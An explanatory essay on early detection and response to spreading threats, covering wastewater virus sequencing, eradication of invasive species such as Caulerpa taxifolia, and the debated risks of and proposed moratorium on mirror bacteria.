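Detecting viruses in wastewater with moderate sensitivity is now fairly cheap. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, estimates that the sequencing needed to detect a virus that has infected one person in 1,000 costs about $1,000 for city sewage and $75 for waste from aircraft toilets. Aircraft waste is cheaper to search because human viruses make up a larger share of it, though the comparison is preliminary.

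In a city of a million, one in 1,000 is 1,000 people. If the signal is proportional to the number of infections, detecting the virus at 100 infections would take ten times as much sequencing, or about $10,000 for city sewage. If the virus doubles every three days, the extra sequencing would find it ten days earlier. But 100 infections is still more than the 20 to 30 cases at which Ferguson and colleagues hoped to begin containment, and many villages like those where their simulated epidemics started have no sewers to sample.

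Wastewater can sometimes reveal much smaller outbreaks. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that works on early detection, reports that its network found measles from a single case among more than a million people. Lungfish Science (2026), a research group, says it detected measles in two states before doctors had reported any cases there. The success rate is unknown because SecureBio has not yet worked out how many cases its sites missed.

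*Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* describes the network, called CASPER, which had collected samples from 27 sites in nine states by December 2025. The sites serve 13 million people, about 4% of the US population. CASPER's fastest warning so far reached a local health department seven days after the sample was taken. If infections double every three days, they grow fivefold in that time. SecureBio hopes to reduce the delay to five days and eventually three. At that growth rate, cutting it from seven days to three would help as much as making the sequencing 2.5 times as sensitive.

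A broader American programme tracks known viruses and their variants. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* reports that the programme's sequencing provided some of the first detections of important COVID-19 variants, including Omicron in 2021. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) recommends restoring federal funding for genomic surveillance to its 2020 to 2025 level of about $360 million a year. That funding supported some 1,500 sites covering 45% of the population, at a little over $2 a year for each person covered. The Brown University Pandemic Center notes that few studies have rigorously analysed the cost-effectiveness of wastewater monitoring, and that scientists still can't reliably estimate the number of infected people from its measurements.

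Even a late warning can be useful if officials can act on it. With measles, they can persuade more people to get vaccinated, and each additional vaccination brings the population closer to the herd immunity threshold.

### The quiet years of an invasion

An invasive species may live in a new place for years before anyone notices, partly because its growth is exponential. If a weed starts on one square metre and doubles its area every year, it needs about 13 years to cover a hectare (10,000 square metres), but only about ten more to cover 1,000 hectares. Some species also grow unusually slowly while they are rare, because they have trouble finding mates or pollinators, or because their seeds have not yet reached the best ground.

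Small populations can also be almost impossible to find. California has run expensive campaigns against the Mediterranean fruit fly since 1975, and biologists still dispute whether each new outbreak comes from new arrivals or from flies that survived the last campaign.

The best-known figures on how area affects the chances of eradication come from a study of California's campaigns against farm weeds by Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn, published in 2002. EPPO, the European and Mediterranean plant protection organisation, uses these figures in its guidance on judging whether eradication is feasible:

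| Infested area | Outcome of eradication |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 hectare | Almost always possible |
| 1 to 100 hectares | About 30% succeeded |
| 100 to 1,000 hectares | About 25% succeeded |
| More than 1,000 hectares | Unlikely, because of the cost |

The infested area here is all the ground over which the weed is scattered, including the gaps between plants, because crews have to search all of it. Eradication success drops most sharply at about one hectare. For the weed that doubles every year, people have 13 years in which eradication is nearly certain to work, but they probably won't know it is there for most of that time.

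The figures don't measure the chance that any particular campaign would succeed, because officials presumably avoid campaigns that look hopeless. Other researchers expect lower success rates in forests and other natural areas than on farmland.

A wider comparison suggests that the extent of an infestation matters more than reaction time. EPPO's *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (2012) describes an analysis of 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. Of the four factors tested (reaction time, extent of the infestation, knowledge of the species' biology, and whether the campaign took place on an island), only extent had a clear relationship with success. Delay still matters, because it gives an infestation time to spread. But a slow species spreads much less in a year than a fast one, so reaction time in years is a poor predictor across 75 species.

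Removing the visible plants is often easier than getting rid of their seeds, which can survive in the soil for many years and each restart the invasion. *Helenium amarum*, an American weed, occupied a site of just over 50 hectares in Queensland, with a few patches nearby. It was discovered in 1953 and took 39 years to eradicate, partly because some plants were hard to spot. For two other weeds in Australia, researchers calculated that eradication would take at least 22 years for one and 23 for the other. At the campaigns' 2008 rate of progress, it would have taken 62 and 248 years, respectively.

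### One alga on two coasts

The same aquarium strain of the green seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* invaded both the Mediterranean and California, allowing an unusually direct comparison of an early and a late response. The seaweed can grow from small fragments, and its toxins deter most animals that might eat it.

In 1984, divers found about one square metre of the invasive seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* off Monaco, below the Oceanographic Museum. By 1989 it had spread over about a hectare. Scientists and officials argued about where it had come from, whether it was harmful and who should deal with it, while anchors and fishing nets carried fragments along the coast. By the end of 2000 it had affected about 13,000 hectares in six countries.

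The area doubled about every four and a half months from 1984 to 1989, and about every ten months from then until 2000. The doubling time grew longer, as expected for something that spreads mainly at its edges. In 1989 the area was near the size at which eradication usually succeeds on land, but by 2000 it was far too large to clear.

In June 2000, divers surveying eelgrass found the strain in a lagoon near San Diego, and it soon turned up at a second site, Huntington Harbour. Treatment of the lagoon began 17 days after the discovery. At the seaweed's early growth rate in the Mediterranean, the patches would have grown only 9% in that time. Divers covered the patches with plastic sheets and pumped chlorine underneath. They then searched for surviving seaweed for several years, and officials declared it eradicated in 2006. The eradication cost around $7 million.

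California had other advantages besides speed. The lagoon was partly enclosed, whereas a quick response on the open coast of Monaco might have missed fragments that currents had carried away. Officials also knew from the Mediterranean invasion what the strain could do, so they did not have to wait for proof of harm.

A similar response worked against the black-striped mussel, which was found in a 12.5-hectare bay in Darwin, Australia, in 1999, probably within six months of its arrival. Officials closed the bay and treated it with bleach and copper sulphate, and the mussel has not reappeared there. These poisons also kill native species, so they can be used in a closed bay but not along hundreds of kilometres of coast.

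The seaweed later died back along much of the Mediterranean coast of France and Italy, for reasons that biologists don't fully understand. Natural causes may therefore limit an invasion even when people can't reverse it.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria have prompted warnings because they might meet very few natural limits. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of most of them. For example, DNA twists to the right, and cells build proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be a cell made entirely of the opposite forms.

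In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a long technical report. Some of them had previously hoped to make mirror cells themselves. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, describes their proposal as a moratorium combined with public discussion of whether and how such research should continue.

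They argue that mirror bacteria could escape much of what normally keeps bacteria in check. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules and break them down with enzymes that fit only the usual forms. The viruses that kill bacteria also depend on matching shapes, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria would struggle to digest a mirror cell. A mirror bacterium could therefore cause serious infections in people, animals and plants while having few enemies in soil and water. The same resistance makes individual mirror molecules attractive as medicines. According to BBC Science Focus, they seem to last longer in the body and provoke less of an immune response.

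None of this requires fast growth. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a patch of soil divide once a day on average and die at the same rate, so their numbers stay constant. A mirror bacterium might find so little usable food there that it divides only once every ten days. If nothing eats or infects it and it survives for 40 days on average, its growth rate is

0.1 − 0.025 = 0.075 per day

and its population doubles about every nine days. These numbers are invented, but they show how a replicator that copies itself a tenth as fast as its neighbours can still increase while they do not. It would also be likely to establish itself. By the birth–death formula, the line of a single founder has a 25% chance of dying out, and the lines of ten founders have about one chance in a million of all doing so.

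To shrink a bacterial population that doubles every nine days, people would have to destroy more than 7% of the cells every day, wherever they were, and nobody has a way to clear a bacterium from open soil or water. The point of irreversible loss might therefore come when the first colony became established outdoors, well before anyone was likely to detect it. In that case there would be no response window, however slowly the bacterium grew.

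The argument depends on whether the growth rate outdoors would be above zero. A mirror bacterium could not use much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat, and it would have to compete for the rest. In the example above, it would die out if it divided only once every 50 days. Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, and they consider it plausible that these would be enough. Researchers cannot safely test this by releasing a mirror bacterium, and laboratory tests would require making one, which Adamala and colleagues oppose.

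Some immunologists think the warning underestimates the body's defences. In an article from the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), the immunologist Perrin objects that the warning lacked a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs available. Perrin adds that causing disease takes complex adaptations, which a mirror bacterium might not have. The objection is strongest for human patients, since some existing drugs might work and chemists might be able to make mirror versions of others. It is much weaker for wild animals and plants, which nobody could treat in large numbers. Even the self-spreading vaccines proposed for wildlife would protect only the species that carried them.

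The essay *Mirror Life* summarises another objection, a historical argument by Alexander Titus, who writes about biotechnology policy, that imagined disasters have repeatedly led to calls for bans. People worried about recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and synthetic cells, but each brought benefits without the feared disasters. The essay concludes that people should estimate the risk correctly instead of dismissing it. The record of past fears is a good reason to distrust predictions of catastrophe in general, but it is less reassuring about a mistake that people could make only once. Genetically modified crops also remain vulnerable to the same insects, fungi and viruses as other plants.

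Not making mirror bacteria also seems to mean giving up little. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which already existed when scientists raised the alarm and which gave their owners a strategic advantage. By most accounts, mirror bacteria offer few benefits. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules for medicine without a living mirror cell, and the 2024 warning did not include a call to stop this work.

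Estimates in 2025 put the first mirror bacterium at least ten years away, though the Carnegie Endowment warned that focused effort and new techniques might shorten that time. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. Two fields are contributing to this ability, with some researchers making mirror molecules and others trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch.

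*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes the steps scientists were taking a year after the warning. Researchers had met in Paris and Manchester during 2025 to discuss where to set the limits, and Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who co-wrote the technical report, told AAI that its authors would hold more meetings in 2026. A moratorium that covers only complete cells allows nearly all the preparatory work, so the last step might become easy for somebody who ignores the moratorium, but one that begins much earlier would stop research with medical uses.

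The call for a moratorium is not binding by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes how influenza researchers voluntarily paused their work on more transmissible viruses, and US government rules on enhanced pathogens followed, most recently updated in 2024. Those rules were developed for viruses and bacteria that already exist. Governments would have to agree on limits for mirror bacteria before there are any to detect.
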